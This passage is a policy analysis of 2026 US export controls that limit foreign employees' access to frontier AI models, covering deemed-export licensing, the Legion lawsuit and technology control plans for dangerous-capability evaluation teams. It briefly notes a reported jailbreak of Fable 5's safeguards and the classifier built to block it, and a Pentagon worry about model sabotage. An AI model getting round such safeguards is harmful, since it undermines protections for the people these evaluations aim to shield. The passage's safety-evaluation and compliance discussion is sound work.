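The June 12 letter did not make clear what the department was controlling. Rozenshtein distinguishes between controls on the weights, on dangerous outputs and on any access to the running model. Each would exclude different staff.

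| What the control covers | Foreign staff who would need a license | Foreign staff who could continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Engineers who can inspect or copy the weights | Evaluators who only send prompts |
| Dangerous outputs | Evaluators who request or read those outputs | Engineers who use the model for ordinary software work |
| Any access to the model | Everyone who uses the model | Only those who do not use it |

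Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights would affect Anthropic's foreign employees but not ordinary customers, because the weights never leave the company's servers. The number of employees excluded would depend on Anthropic's internal security, since a license requirement for the weights affects only the foreign persons who could otherwise access them.

A control on outputs would affect hazard-domain evaluators most, because their job is to obtain the answers that the government wants to contain. Existing law treats a single controlled answer similarly. The letter, as Anthropic and Reuters describe it, went further and covered any access to the models.

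An access control is the simplest to state and excludes the most people. It applies equally to a British evaluator who asks Mythos 5 to attack a power grid and a British lawyer who asks it to summarize a lease. Rozenshtein writes that the department would have to defend such a ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards were that weak.

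### Why the order could have kept out the people needed for the repair

The government wanted Anthropic to fix Fable 5's safeguards, but the order restricted who could work on them. Rozenshtein warns that even a control on weights alone might have barred some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The actual order was broader, which made barring them more likely.

To repair the flaw, Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect and block the behavior in Amazon's report. Researchers can build a classifier without access to the main model's weights, but they have to know what it should catch. In practice, someone has to repeat the jailbreak on Fable 5, read the answers, train the classifier on similar examples and try the attack again. Without a license, a foreign researcher could not do the steps that used Fable 5.

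The second letter did not fully solve this problem. From June 26, Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, but the faulty safeguards were on Fable 5. A Canadian specialist could therefore study the underlying model's capabilities but still needed a license to test the new classifier on Fable 5. That restriction lasted until June 30, when the repair was complete.

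Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. It therefore made the repair within 18 days despite the order. Its accounts do not give the number of foreign nationals on its safeguards team, so they do not show how much the order slowed the work. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch, partly by moving staff from other teams. A company that expands a team this quickly may not know in advance how many of the people it needs are foreign persons.

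The order also excluded outside testers. Britain's AI Security Institute was evaluating the models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic could not have preserved the institute's access by hiring only Americans for its own staff.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025, had dealt with foreign employees more carefully. It created entry 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that the entry covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, about twice as many as the most advanced models of the time had used. The entry required a license to export those weights to any country but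 left out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

The rule exempted deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories, including Canada, Japan and Taiwan, as long as any ultimate parent company was also based in one of them. The exemption depended on where the employer was headquartered and the employee's position, not citizenship. Anthropic could therefore have let a Chinese national with a permanent job there work with the weights without a license, but it probably would have needed one for a British consultant hired for a month of testing.

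The drafters thus left companies in trusted countries to vet their own permanent staff. This kept research teams together but offered little protection against an employee who meant to steal the weights. The June 2026 order instead treated every foreign employee as a possible route to a hostile military, however long they had worked at the company.

The 2025 rule took effect on January 13 of that year, with May 15 as the main compliance date, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. That May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the entry for model weights stayed in the regulations until the repeal in November 2026. In June 2026 the department therefore still had a control on model weights that exempted permanent employees, but it chose a different legal basis with no such exemption.

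### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. Legion is a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, and its development team includes Canadians who work from Canada, according to The Next Web. In its complaint, Legion called the harm from losing Fable 5 "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the order aside. It also said it would seek a preliminary order blocking enforcement.

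Legion argues that the government exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a statute on international emergencies, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion probably chose this argument because the 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute on judicial review of federal agencies. Showing that the department made a poor decision is therefore unlikely to be enough, so Legion needs to show that the department acted outside its authority.

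The court appears not to have ruled in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* by early December 2026. The controls ended a week after Legion filed, which gives the government a reason to ask for dismissal, because federal courts normally decide only live disputes. Legion could respond that the department may impose the controls again, and could cite Lutnick's second letter, in which he reserved the right to adjust the requirements.

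Even a victory for Legion might not settle how the rules apply to foreign evaluators inside the United States. Its Canadian developers use the model from Canada, so their case concerns ordinary exports by remote access. A court could find that remote access is not an export without deciding what happens when a foreign employee in San Francisco works directly with the weights.

### Whether later restrictions depend on nationality

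The government's later measures have mostly distinguished between organizations rather than between individual employees. OpenAI began its June 26 release of GPT-5.6 with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. An executive order of June 2 had created a voluntary review of up to 30 days for advanced models before release. HSF Kramer notes that the order expressly does not create a licensing requirement.

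The BIS rule of November 19, 2026, depends on where a company is headquartered, not on its employees' citizenship. Morrison Foerster explains that exporters need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are based, or have an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese citizen who works for Anthropic therefore does not trigger the requirement.

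The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around its limits on chips. Under the rule, whether exporting the chips requires a license depends on how a data center will use them. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on remote access but does not entirely overturn it. The rule does not settle whether a foreign person who asks a model a question receives an export.

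How the companies and the government handled cryptographic findings in December 2026 is harder to assess. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects internet traffic. In a joint statement published on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026), they said they had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods.

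Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times report that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The companies' statement announced no pause. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likens the agency's efforts to a secret regulatory regime.

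The reported request limits the team's size and requires coordination with the agency, and neither condition would exclude a foreign mathematician. Nationality could still matter if the agency shares classified information with the team, because members would then need security clearances, which the government normally grants only to US citizens.

The ordinary deemed export rules may also apply to the findings. Because the companies have withheld their methods, the methods do not count as published information. A method is controlled technology if, for example, it is necessary to build a code-breaking system that the EAR control. Explaining such a method to a foreign colleague is a deemed export, even if the NSA never mentioned nationality.

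## The proposal to bar foreign employees from frontier models

Before the June 12 letter to Anthropic, Trump administration officials had considered barring foreign employees of US laboratories from frontier models, the most capable AI systems. The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* made the idea public on June 16, 2026. Under such a rule, evaluation teams could lose their foreign members even if no test produced controlled information.

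### What officials proposed

Officials raised the idea early in the discussions that led to the June 2 executive order, but the final order left it out, according to *“Fable5下架”引发AI监管“武器化”猜测*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn in which Dong Jing (董静) summarizes a report by The Information. Just Security attributes the omission to industry pushback.

Dong describes the proposal as limiting foreign employees' access, while Just Security describes it as barring access. Neither account identifies the officials or quotes a draft, so it is unclear which models the rule would have covered or whether it would have applied to green card holders. If officials had used export law's definition of a foreign person, the Iranian-born green card holder on the five-person team in San Francisco could have kept access, while the Canadian, the Brazilian and the Chinese national would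 have lost it.

Days after the order, the administration took a different approach in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies and listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as one kind of help. Vetting is most useful to a company that intends to keep its foreign staff. A week later, the June 12 letter imposed much the same restriction on Anthropic that officials had dropped for the whole industry.

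OpenAI had not received a letter but acted as if it might. Dong reports that Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff in an internal message that the company had strongly urged the government to recognize that building AI takes talented people from around the world. The AI companies share an interest in hiring foreign researchers, but OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, told employees not to coordinate a response with Anthropic or other laboratories, because antitrust rules applied.

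### Whether the idea has returned

By early December 2026, no official appears to have publicly proposed an industry-wide ban. The closest statement came in October from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, who handles the government's relationship with the laboratories. When an interviewer from The Information asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, he said they were and cited past limits on exporting encryption and on foreign nationals' use of a technology (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

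Michael described a penalty for companies that refuse to cooperate, whereas the earlier idea, as reported, would have applied to companies regardless of their conduct. A penalty may be easier to impose, because another is-informed letter would be enough. But a penalty would also be harder for an evaluation team to plan for, because a foreign specialist's access would depend on the employer's relations with the U.S. government.

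The administration has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to delay giving evaluators in Britain access to new models, a request that did not concern British employees in California. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relays a September report that officials wanted to secure US systems before the companies shared new models with partners.

A wider framework for AI models is harder to assess because the administration had not published it by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it is unclear which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Outsiders therefore cannot rule out that it also restricts foreign employees.

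Immigration policy could remove foreign evaluators even without an export rule. Rahman reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that Anthropic, in a 2026 filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, warned investors that its positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel." Companies list many risks in such filings, including some that never happen, so the warning is not evidence that the government plans to do this. But the administration has proposed charging a $103,265 fee on some H-1B petitions and ending the 60-day period that workers on these visas can stay after losing a job. A judge had blocked an earlier $100,000 fee.

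### The case for keeping foreign staff out

An employee can steal information without breaking in, because the company has already given them access to it. The best-documented theft from an American AI company was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the Justice Department, he copied more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described the chips and software in the data centers where Google trains its models. During this period he was in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was setting up another.

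In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison. To convict him of espionage, the jury had to find that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body connected to it.

The indictment also alleged that Ding had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building while he was in China, so that he appeared to be at work. Google, one of the world's most capable technology companies, did not stop him for about a year, so supporters of a ban can reasonably ask whether a much younger company would do better.

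An evaluator might cause more harm than Ding while taking less information. Ding copied files, which left traces that investigators could follow. A specialist who reads a model's working method for making a toxin might remember the few steps that matter, and no monitoring software would detect that.

Foreign governments can also put pressure on people who have no wish to steal information. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and an American company cannot prevent an official in Beijing from threatening a researcher's parents. A background check looks for debts, deception or divided loyalties, so it might clear a loyal employee who could later be coerced through relatives into handing over information.

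These arguments support a narrower rule than a ban on all foreign employees. Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the government is particularly worried about Chinese citizens who work on frontier models, as Dong reports. The threat to relatives in China hardly applies to a Canadian whose family lives in Toronto.

Ding's case is also weaker support for this proposal than it seems. The Justice Department described him as a Chinese national, but that does not establish that he was a foreign person under export law, because a Chinese national with a green card is a US person. The files he stole were about data centers, not models, so a rule that only cut off foreign employees' access to frontier models would not have blocked his access to them.

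### The Pentagon's filings on Anthropic's staff

Michael had already raised the issue of foreign staff in March 2026, during Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In a court declaration, Michael said that Anthropic employed many foreign nationals to build its models. According to Dong, he argued that this increased the risk from adversaries if those employees had to obey their home countries' intelligence laws.

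The filings do contain the claim, but it does not seem to have been central to the Pentagon's decision. Michael had written a four-page memorandum on March 2 to justify the label, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes its conclusion at length. The conclusion cites Anthropic's contract terms, its alleged demand for a role in approving operations, its statements to the press and its questions about how the military had used its technology, but not its foreign employees.

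In its August 27 ruling for Anthropic, the court found that the government was relying on only one factor unique to the company, "trust." That makes sense because other leading laboratories recruit from the same international pool, so any danger that foreign staff posed to the military would not be unique to Anthropic. The court also noted that on March 4, two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. An official who believed that Anthropic's workforce was compromised would have had little reason to want that contract.

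In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation made under a different law. According to HSF Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That concern does not depend on the nationality of the company's engineers.

The lawsuit also concerned sabotage, a different danger from the one that evaluations raise. The Pentagon feared that someone at Anthropic might tamper with a model the military depended on. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter a model once it is running on the military's systems, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version first. Those facts make sabotage by a foreign engineer harder, but they don't prevent an evaluator from taking a dangerous answer home.

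Before the dispute, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. This counts somewhat in the company's favor, but the vetting for a facility clearance mainly checks the organization, its ownership and its key managers. It does not mean that the government examined every foreign researcher.

### How many people a ban would affect

There are no published figures for the share of foreign persons at leading AI companies. Commentators usually rely on statistics from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, and from the Global AI Talent Tracker by MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy. Just Security cites both. Rahman adds a count of Anthropic's visa approvals from US Citizenship and Immigration Services.

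| Figure | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| About 70 percent (CSET) | Leading AI researchers in the United States who were foreign-born or foreign-educated | July 2023 |
| 38 percent (MacroPolo) | Authors at NeurIPS and other leading AI conferences whose undergraduate degrees were from China | 2024, up from 29 percent five years earlier |
| 72 percent (MacroPolo) | China-educated AI researchers who work at US institutions | Described as current in 2026 |
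| 219 people (Immigration Services) | Anthropic workers approved for H-1B visas | Fiscal years 2021 to 2026 |

CSET's 70 percent figure overstates the share of foreign persons. "Foreign-born" includes people who have since become citizens or permanent residents, or received asylum, and "foreign-educated" adds Americans who studied abroad. None of these people would lose access under a rule that used the export law definition. Since nearly every foreign person was born abroad, 70 percent is best read as a rough ceiling for this group in 2023.

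MacroPolo's measure can overcount or undercount Chinese citizens. A Chinese-born American citizen with a degree from Tsinghua University counts as China-educated, while a Chinese citizen who came to Michigan as an undergraduate does not. The 38 percent figure covers conference authors worldwide, but it could be mistaken for a figure about the American workforce because MacroPolo's earlier edition, based on the 2022 NeurIPS conference, gave the same percentage for leading researchers at US institutions.

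These researchers tend to stay. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment study found that of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions. Some will have received green cards by now, but others will still be waiting, because annual limits for each country of birth create long queues for people born in China and India. As a result, a researcher from Denmark and one from India who arrived on the same day can have different rights under export law ten years later.

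The count of 219 H-1B approvals is newer and more specific, but it is not enough for a sound estimate of how many Anthropic employees a ban would exclude. It covers every kind of job and omits people on other common visas, including O-1, TN and student visas. It may also include people who have left the company or become permanent residents. A sound estimate would require the immigration status of current staff. An estimate for evaluation teams would require further information, because a team that tests for biological weapons risk may include virologists who have never published at an AI conference.

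### Whether nationality predicts theft

A rule based on citizenship can miss people who violate export controls, as two cases described earlier show. John Reece Roth, an American professor, gave two foreign students access to military data. A jury convicted Chi Mak, a naturalized citizen, of trying to export a defense article to China. A ban on foreign employees would not have kept out either man, although it would have kept out Roth's students.

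In a similar case, the Saudi government infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 by recruiting employees who had access to user data, including a US citizen. Prosecutors accused two employees of passing users' private information to Saudi officials. Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, left for Saudi Arabia before the FBI could arrest him. In 2022, a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, the US citizen, of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent.

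A few cases cannot show how well nationality predicts theft, and neither can a count of every prosecution, because convictions partly reflect where investigators look. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, which concentrated on economic espionage and related offenses linked to China. The program would have produced more cases against people with Chinese connections even if they had offended at the same rate as everyone else. Prosecution counts can also understate theft, because they omit spies who were never caught.

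The effect of a ban depends on how much more likely foreign persons are to steal secrets than US persons. Suppose a hypothetical company employs 800 US persons and 200 foreign persons, and one in every 1,000 US persons would steal secrets if given the chance. If foreign persons are ten times as likely to do so, the company should expect 0.8 thieves in the first group and two in the second. A ban would prevent about 70 percent of the expected thefts, but would also exclude 198 people who would have done nothing wrong. If the two groups steal at the same rate, a ban would prevent only 20 percent of the expected thefts and exclude almost 200 innocent people.

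Supporters could accept the first of these trade-offs for a model that gives working instructions for a biological weapon, where one theft might be catastrophic. It makes much less sense for a model that mostly writes software. The calculation also assumes that the company's only option is to exclude people. Just Security argues for looking at each person's contacts and conduct, with closer checks on those who run chemical, biological or cyber evaluations. If such checks can find even some of the likely thieves in both groups, a ban adds less protection.

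The Law Reform Institute, which wrote the Just Security article, had already recommended managing foreign employees' access through internal controls, so it has an earlier position to defend. AI companies also have a commercial reason to defend international hiring. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but neither the companies nor the Institute has published data on how often foreign AI researchers steal.

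### Where excluded researchers would go

A ban might also send knowledge abroad faster than theft would. China recruits scientists through programs such as Qiming, and Just Security reports that China has approached leading researchers who have no ties to the country. An engineer who loses access to an American laboratory's models may take a job in Beijing and bring years of legitimately gained experience. Trade secret law would still protect Google's files, but the engineer would still know how to train a model.

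The United States has barred a foreign expert from secret work before. In 1950 it revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, because it suspected him of communist links. The government held him for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led the country's missile program. His case is extreme, and nobody can know what he would have done if the government had trusted him, but it shows that an expert removed from secret work can still use that expertise elsewhere.

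Rozenshtein similarly warns that even a control limited to model weights would, over time, make it very difficult for American companies to attract the foreign researchers they need, which would threaten the country's lead in AI. The risk is plausible, though its size would depend on how many researchers need access to the restricted models. A rule that kept foreign employees out of a few dangerous tests would probably deter far fewer applicants than one that denied them access to the company's main product.

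### What is known about the effect on evaluations

The direct safety argument against the proposal is that losing foreign specialists leaves a team with fewer people who can write difficult questions and recognize a dangerous answer. In a biological evaluation, a less experienced grader may dismiss a protocol that would work, and the company may then release the model with safeguards that are too weak. The grader may also overestimate the danger of an answer, which would lead the company to block harmless research.

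The evidence that barring foreign employees would weaken evaluations is thin and mostly expert opinion. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that many leading biosecurity experts are foreign citizens, but they do not measure how much worse evaluations become without them. The cybersecurity executives who opposed the June 12 order warned that it could help America's adversaries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). They know the field well, but they were objecting to the loss of tools for defending computers, not to weaker evaluations.

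Anthropic's quick repair of Fable 5 under the June order does not settle the question, because the company has not disclosed how many foreign researchers it had to work without. A useful study would give the same model to two teams, one chosen from all available specialists and one limited to US persons, and compare the dangerous abilities each team found. The result would probably vary by subject. American companies can hire from a large domestic supply of software security testers, so losing a foreign colleague may weaken a cyber evaluation only slightly. But few people anywhere have grown Nipah virus in a high-containment laboratory, and a team that loses one of them may not find a replacement before the model's release date.

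## Licenses and technology control plans

A company that cannot replace a foreign virologist can ask the government for a license to show that person controlled information. A license takes weeks or months, and an evaluation often lasts only a few weeks. In the meantime, the company needs a technology control plan, a written procedure for deciding who may access controlled information and for enforcing and recording those decisions.

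### Applying to the Commerce Department

If the company in San Francisco wants the Brazilian and the Chinese national on its five-person team to read a model's instructions for producing Nipah virus, it needs a license under the EAR for each of them.

The company first has to classify the information. Instructions for producing a listed virus fall under entry 1E001. The company may make that classification itself or ask BIS for an official one, but BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* gives an average response time of 201 days for such requests. The company also cannot classify the model's answers before the test begins, because the model has not yet produced them.

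The company then files two applications, because BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) allow only one foreign person per application, and BIS sends back any that list more. Each application needs copies of the person's passport, visa and work authorization, a letter of explanation, a resume and the company's technology control plan.

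The letter has to state where the release will happen, what form it will take and what the evaluator will do with the technology. Under the guidelines, "for research purposes" is too vague. The company might write that the evaluator will read and grade answers about growing listed viruses, in a named office, to check whether the model needs stronger safeguards. This wording sets the limits of the license. If the letter mentions only viruses, the license will not cover an answer about anthrax, which is caused by a bacterium. A letter that covers every listed pathogen avoids this problem but gives the reviewers more to object to.

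The resume lists the evaluator's place of birth, every citizenship and permanent residency, education, jobs, publications and military service, and it has to explain any gaps. BIS uses it to judge the risk that the technology will reach unauthorized people. So although only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts in deciding whether the EAR require a license, an earlier one can still affect whether BIS grants it. The company can add points in the evaluator's favor, such as family in the United States or a rare skill like growing Nipah virus in a high-containment laboratory.

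An evaluator's current employer can create a license requirement that nationality alone would not. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* describe an Indian citizen on sabbatical from an organization on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that face extra export restrictions. Because the organization still employs him, releasing technology to him counts as releasing it to the organization, and this requires a license even if the technology could otherwise go to India without one. The same would be true of a Chinese virologist on leave from a listed institute, but not of one who had resigned.

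BIS has nine days for an initial review of each application, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. It may then refer the application to other agencies, usually the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If the agencies disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee and, if necessary, to a more senior committee. BIS must decide the case or refer it to the president within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant to answer a question. Disputes are uncommon. BIS reports that the Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases in fiscal year 2023, out of nearly 38,000 applications.

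BIS's stated policy is to approve a deemed export license if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the applicant accepts the license conditions. BIS also considers the licensing policy for the technology itself, so an application for a Chinese national faces the stricter review that applies to China.

The standard conditions in the BIS guidelines require the evaluator to certify in writing that she understands the license and will not pass the technology on without getting any authorization the EAR require. The company must enforce the limits on what she may see and report once a year on whether her immigration status or employment has changed. BIS licenses are generally valid for four years, according to BIS (2023), but a deemed export license also lapses if the visa or work authorization does. If the evaluator receives a green card, the company reports it and no longer needs the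 license.

Until BIS decides, neither evaluator may read the Nipah answers. They can still write questions from their own knowledge, work with public test sets such as WMDP, see the scores and run compiled testing software. Under License Exception ACE, they can also read a model's instructions for developing intrusion software, so the company could temporarily move them to the cyber evaluation. None of this replaces having an experienced virologist grade the answers, which may be why the company hired them.

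### The State Department's form DSP-5

If the team also tests whether the model can explain how to turn anthrax into a weapon, the company needs permission from the State Department. DDTC's *Licensing of Foreign Persons Employed by a U.S. Person* describes the procedure as of July 2012. The employer applies on form DSP-5, and DDTC recommends one license per employee, covering all of that person's work with technical data.

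The application includes a cover letter, passport, work authorization, resume and job description. It also needs a detailed description of the technical data, with copies "as necessary." This requirement is awkward for an evaluation team because the data does not exist until the model answers. US persons could run the test first and attach their transcripts to the application, but the evaluation would probably be over by the time DDTC replied.

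The employee signs a nondisclosure agreement and promises to report any technical data received by accident. The company must have internal procedures to prevent unauthorized access. It keeps these on file, whereas BIS wants to see the technology control plan. If the data includes know-how for manufacturing significant military equipment, as defined in the ITAR, the company and the employee also have to sign form DSP-83, a further commitment about how they will use the data.

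The license lasts four years or until the employee's permission to stay in the country expires, whichever comes first. It remains valid if the employee renews the work authorization, or applies to renew it, before it lapses. Only regular employees qualify, meaning people whom the US company alone pays, hires and fires. A specialist on loan from a British institute would need a different kind of authorization. If a licensed employee works with an outside evaluation firm, the employer must tell the firm that a foreign person is taking part.

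The Brazilian could obtain this license, but the Chinese national probably could not, because the State Department has a policy of denial for China. The company should assume she will never read those answers. Overall denial rates are a poor guide to her chances, because employers have little reason to file applications that the policy already rules out. In fiscal year 2021, DDTC denied only 0.7 percent of license applications and approved 81 percent, according to CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices*.

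### How long a license takes

The latest public BIS statistics specifically on deemed exports appear to cover 2018 to 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022) reports that in 2020 BIS denied three of 482 licenses to release controlled technology to Chinese nationals. That denial rate is under 1 percent, but it covers every kind of technology, and a company is unlikely to apply for someone it expects BIS to refuse. The rate therefore does not indicate how BIS treats a request to show a Chinese national how to grow a dangerous virus.

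More recent figures combine deemed exports with ordinary shipments. In fiscal year 2023, BIS processed 37,943 applications in an average of 38 days. It approved 85 percent, returned 13 percent without a decision and denied 2 percent. In calendar year 2025, it processed about 30,500 in an average of 62 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*.

A July 2026 letter to BIS from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) compares the 62-day average with the 38 days of 2023 and calls the increase stark. BIS compares it with the 60 days of 2024 and points out that the government shut down for 43 days in late 2025. Both comparisons are accurate, and most of the increase had happened by 2024.

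However, the official average excludes pending applications, so delays could be considerably worse than 62 days suggests, and there is some evidence that they are. In February 2025 BIS's online tracking system showed applications as "Hold Without Action," although some later moved forward, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025). The Senate letter cites reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely despite the 90-day limit, and says the Commerce Department had lost about a fifth of its staff. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) describes applications pending for one to two years. Most of the companies it surveyed said comparable applications had taken one to three months before the current administration.

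The CSIS survey, conducted between January and March 2026, is the most relevant because respondents mentioned "particularly long delays for deemed exports." More than half reported average review times of over 180 days, but CSIS does not give a separate figure for deemed exports. Only 31 exporters gave substantive answers, about two-thirds of them were in the semiconductor industry, and companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond.

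For years, applications involving China have taken longer than average. Shepardson, of Reuters, reported that they took about 77 days on average in fiscal year 2022, when the average for all applications was about 40. The table compares these figures with the legal limit.

| Applications covered | Days | Approximate weeks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, fiscal year 2023 (average) | 38 | 5 | BIS |
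| All, 2025 (average) | 62 | 9 | BIS |
| Involving China, fiscal year 2022 (average) | 77 | 11 | Shepardson |
| Legal limit | 90 | 13 | CSIS |
| Surveyed firms without China as a main market, early 2026 (median) | 135 | 19 | CSIS |
| Surveyed firms with China as a main market, early 2026 (median) | 210 | 30 | CSIS |

Bloomfield and colleagues write that authorization from either agency can take a month or more, while competition pushes AI companies to finish evaluations within weeks. If the company applied on the first day of a three-week evaluation, the license would arrive after the evaluation ended, even at the 2023 average processing time. At the 2025 average, the company could complete nearly three such evaluations before the Brazilian was allowed to read the model's answers about Nipah.

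### Licenses that last for years

The company can avoid most of this delay by applying well before it needs the license. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that both agencies can issue multiyear authorizations, which allow repeated disclosures to a named person without a new application each time. If the company tests a model every three months, a four-year license could cover 16 evaluations. The Brazilian might miss the first one and take part in the rest.

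The best time to apply for a license is when the company hires an evaluator or moves an employee onto the team. The employer may already have promised this in the worker's H-1B petition.

A long license helps less when the team's membership changes often. A consultant who joins for a month may leave before BIS decides, and a replacement needs a separate application. The company also has to apply again if a later model gives useful advice on a toxin that the original letter did not mention, before it shows that advice to the Brazilian. A company that expects this should list the agents it plans to test over several years and not base the application on the current model's abilities alone.

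### What goes into a technology control plan

BIS looks for six elements in a technology control plan: management commitment, a physical security plan, an information security plan, staff screening procedures, training, and a self-evaluation program. BIS drew up this list before 2013 for companies that kept their secrets in filing cabinets, on servers or on a factory floor, where a guard or a password could keep an unauthorized engineer from reaching them.

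Access to an AI model is harder to restrict than access to stored files because the model produces new information whenever someone asks. Just Security notes that access logs in other industries record who opened which file, and it recommends that AI laboratories log employees' queries to internal models and the models' responses. These logs can deter misuse, help detect violations and provide the records a company needs if it decides to disclose a violation to the government.

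A log of every answer includes the most dangerous ones, so the company has to restrict access to it as carefully as to the model. A foreign employee who maintains the logging system should not be able to read the log's contents. A log also cannot prevent a release, because the Brazilian has already read the answer by the time his conversation appears in it.

In 2023 the Commerce Department's inspector general examined rules that let companies release certain advanced chip technology to Chinese nationals in the United States without a license. BIS told the auditors that it relied partly on the companies' internal processes, according to the Commerce Department OIG's *Excluding Deemed Exports and Reexports from 15 C.F.R. § 742.6(a)(6)*. The inspector general warned that this could pose a significant risk of technology reaching China's military. The OIG's follow-up audit, *BIS' Export License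 Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024), found the licensing process adequate but concluded that BIS had not minimized the risk of unauthorized releases. The audits mainly criticized a gap in the license requirements, but they are also a reason to check that a technology control plan works.

### A plan at work in an AI laboratory

A plan for the five-person team could begin with access tiers. Everyone in the company might see the scores and general conclusions. The evaluators would also see the prompts, unless a prompt contained controlled technology. Access to the answers would depend on the subject and each person's status, so the Canadian could open the Nipah folder but not the ricin folder. The Brazilian could open the Nipah folder once his license arrived.

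The most important safeguard is to have a US person read each answer before anyone else does. The steps might be as follows:

1. The Brazilian writes a question about Nipah virus from his own knowledge and submits it.
2. The US citizen or the green card holder puts it to the model. The system records the question and the answer in an encrypted store.
3. That person reads the answer and checks whether it contains controlled information, which list it falls under and whether someone has already published it.
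4. If the answer only repeats a paper in an open-access journal, everyone can read it under the EAR. If it contains unpublished production steps, the two US persons and the Canadian can read it. If it describes a weapon, only the US persons can, and they send it to the company's lawyers.
5. The Brazilian receives the score and a redacted answer without the controlled steps.

This procedure works only if the person who screens the answers knows enough virology to recognize a controlled step, and the company may have hired the Brazilian because nobody else on the team knew enough. If a US person misses the step and passes it on, the company will have made a deemed export despite following its plan.

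Screening is also slow. If an evaluation produces 1,000 answers and 100 of them need two hours of expert analysis each, that analysis would take one person 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, which is longer than many evaluations last. The company could release the 900 easier answers first. Given Just Security's doubts about automated classification, it is safer to use software to choose which answers a person should read first than to clear answers for release.

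Conversations are harder to handle than single questions because an evaluator testing whether a model can guide an attacker needs to read each reply before deciding what to ask next. If every reply waits in a queue, a 20-turn conversation could take days. The US citizen can run the conversation herself, using a list of questions the Brazilian prepared, but she cannot ask him how to respond to a suspicious third step without describing it to him.

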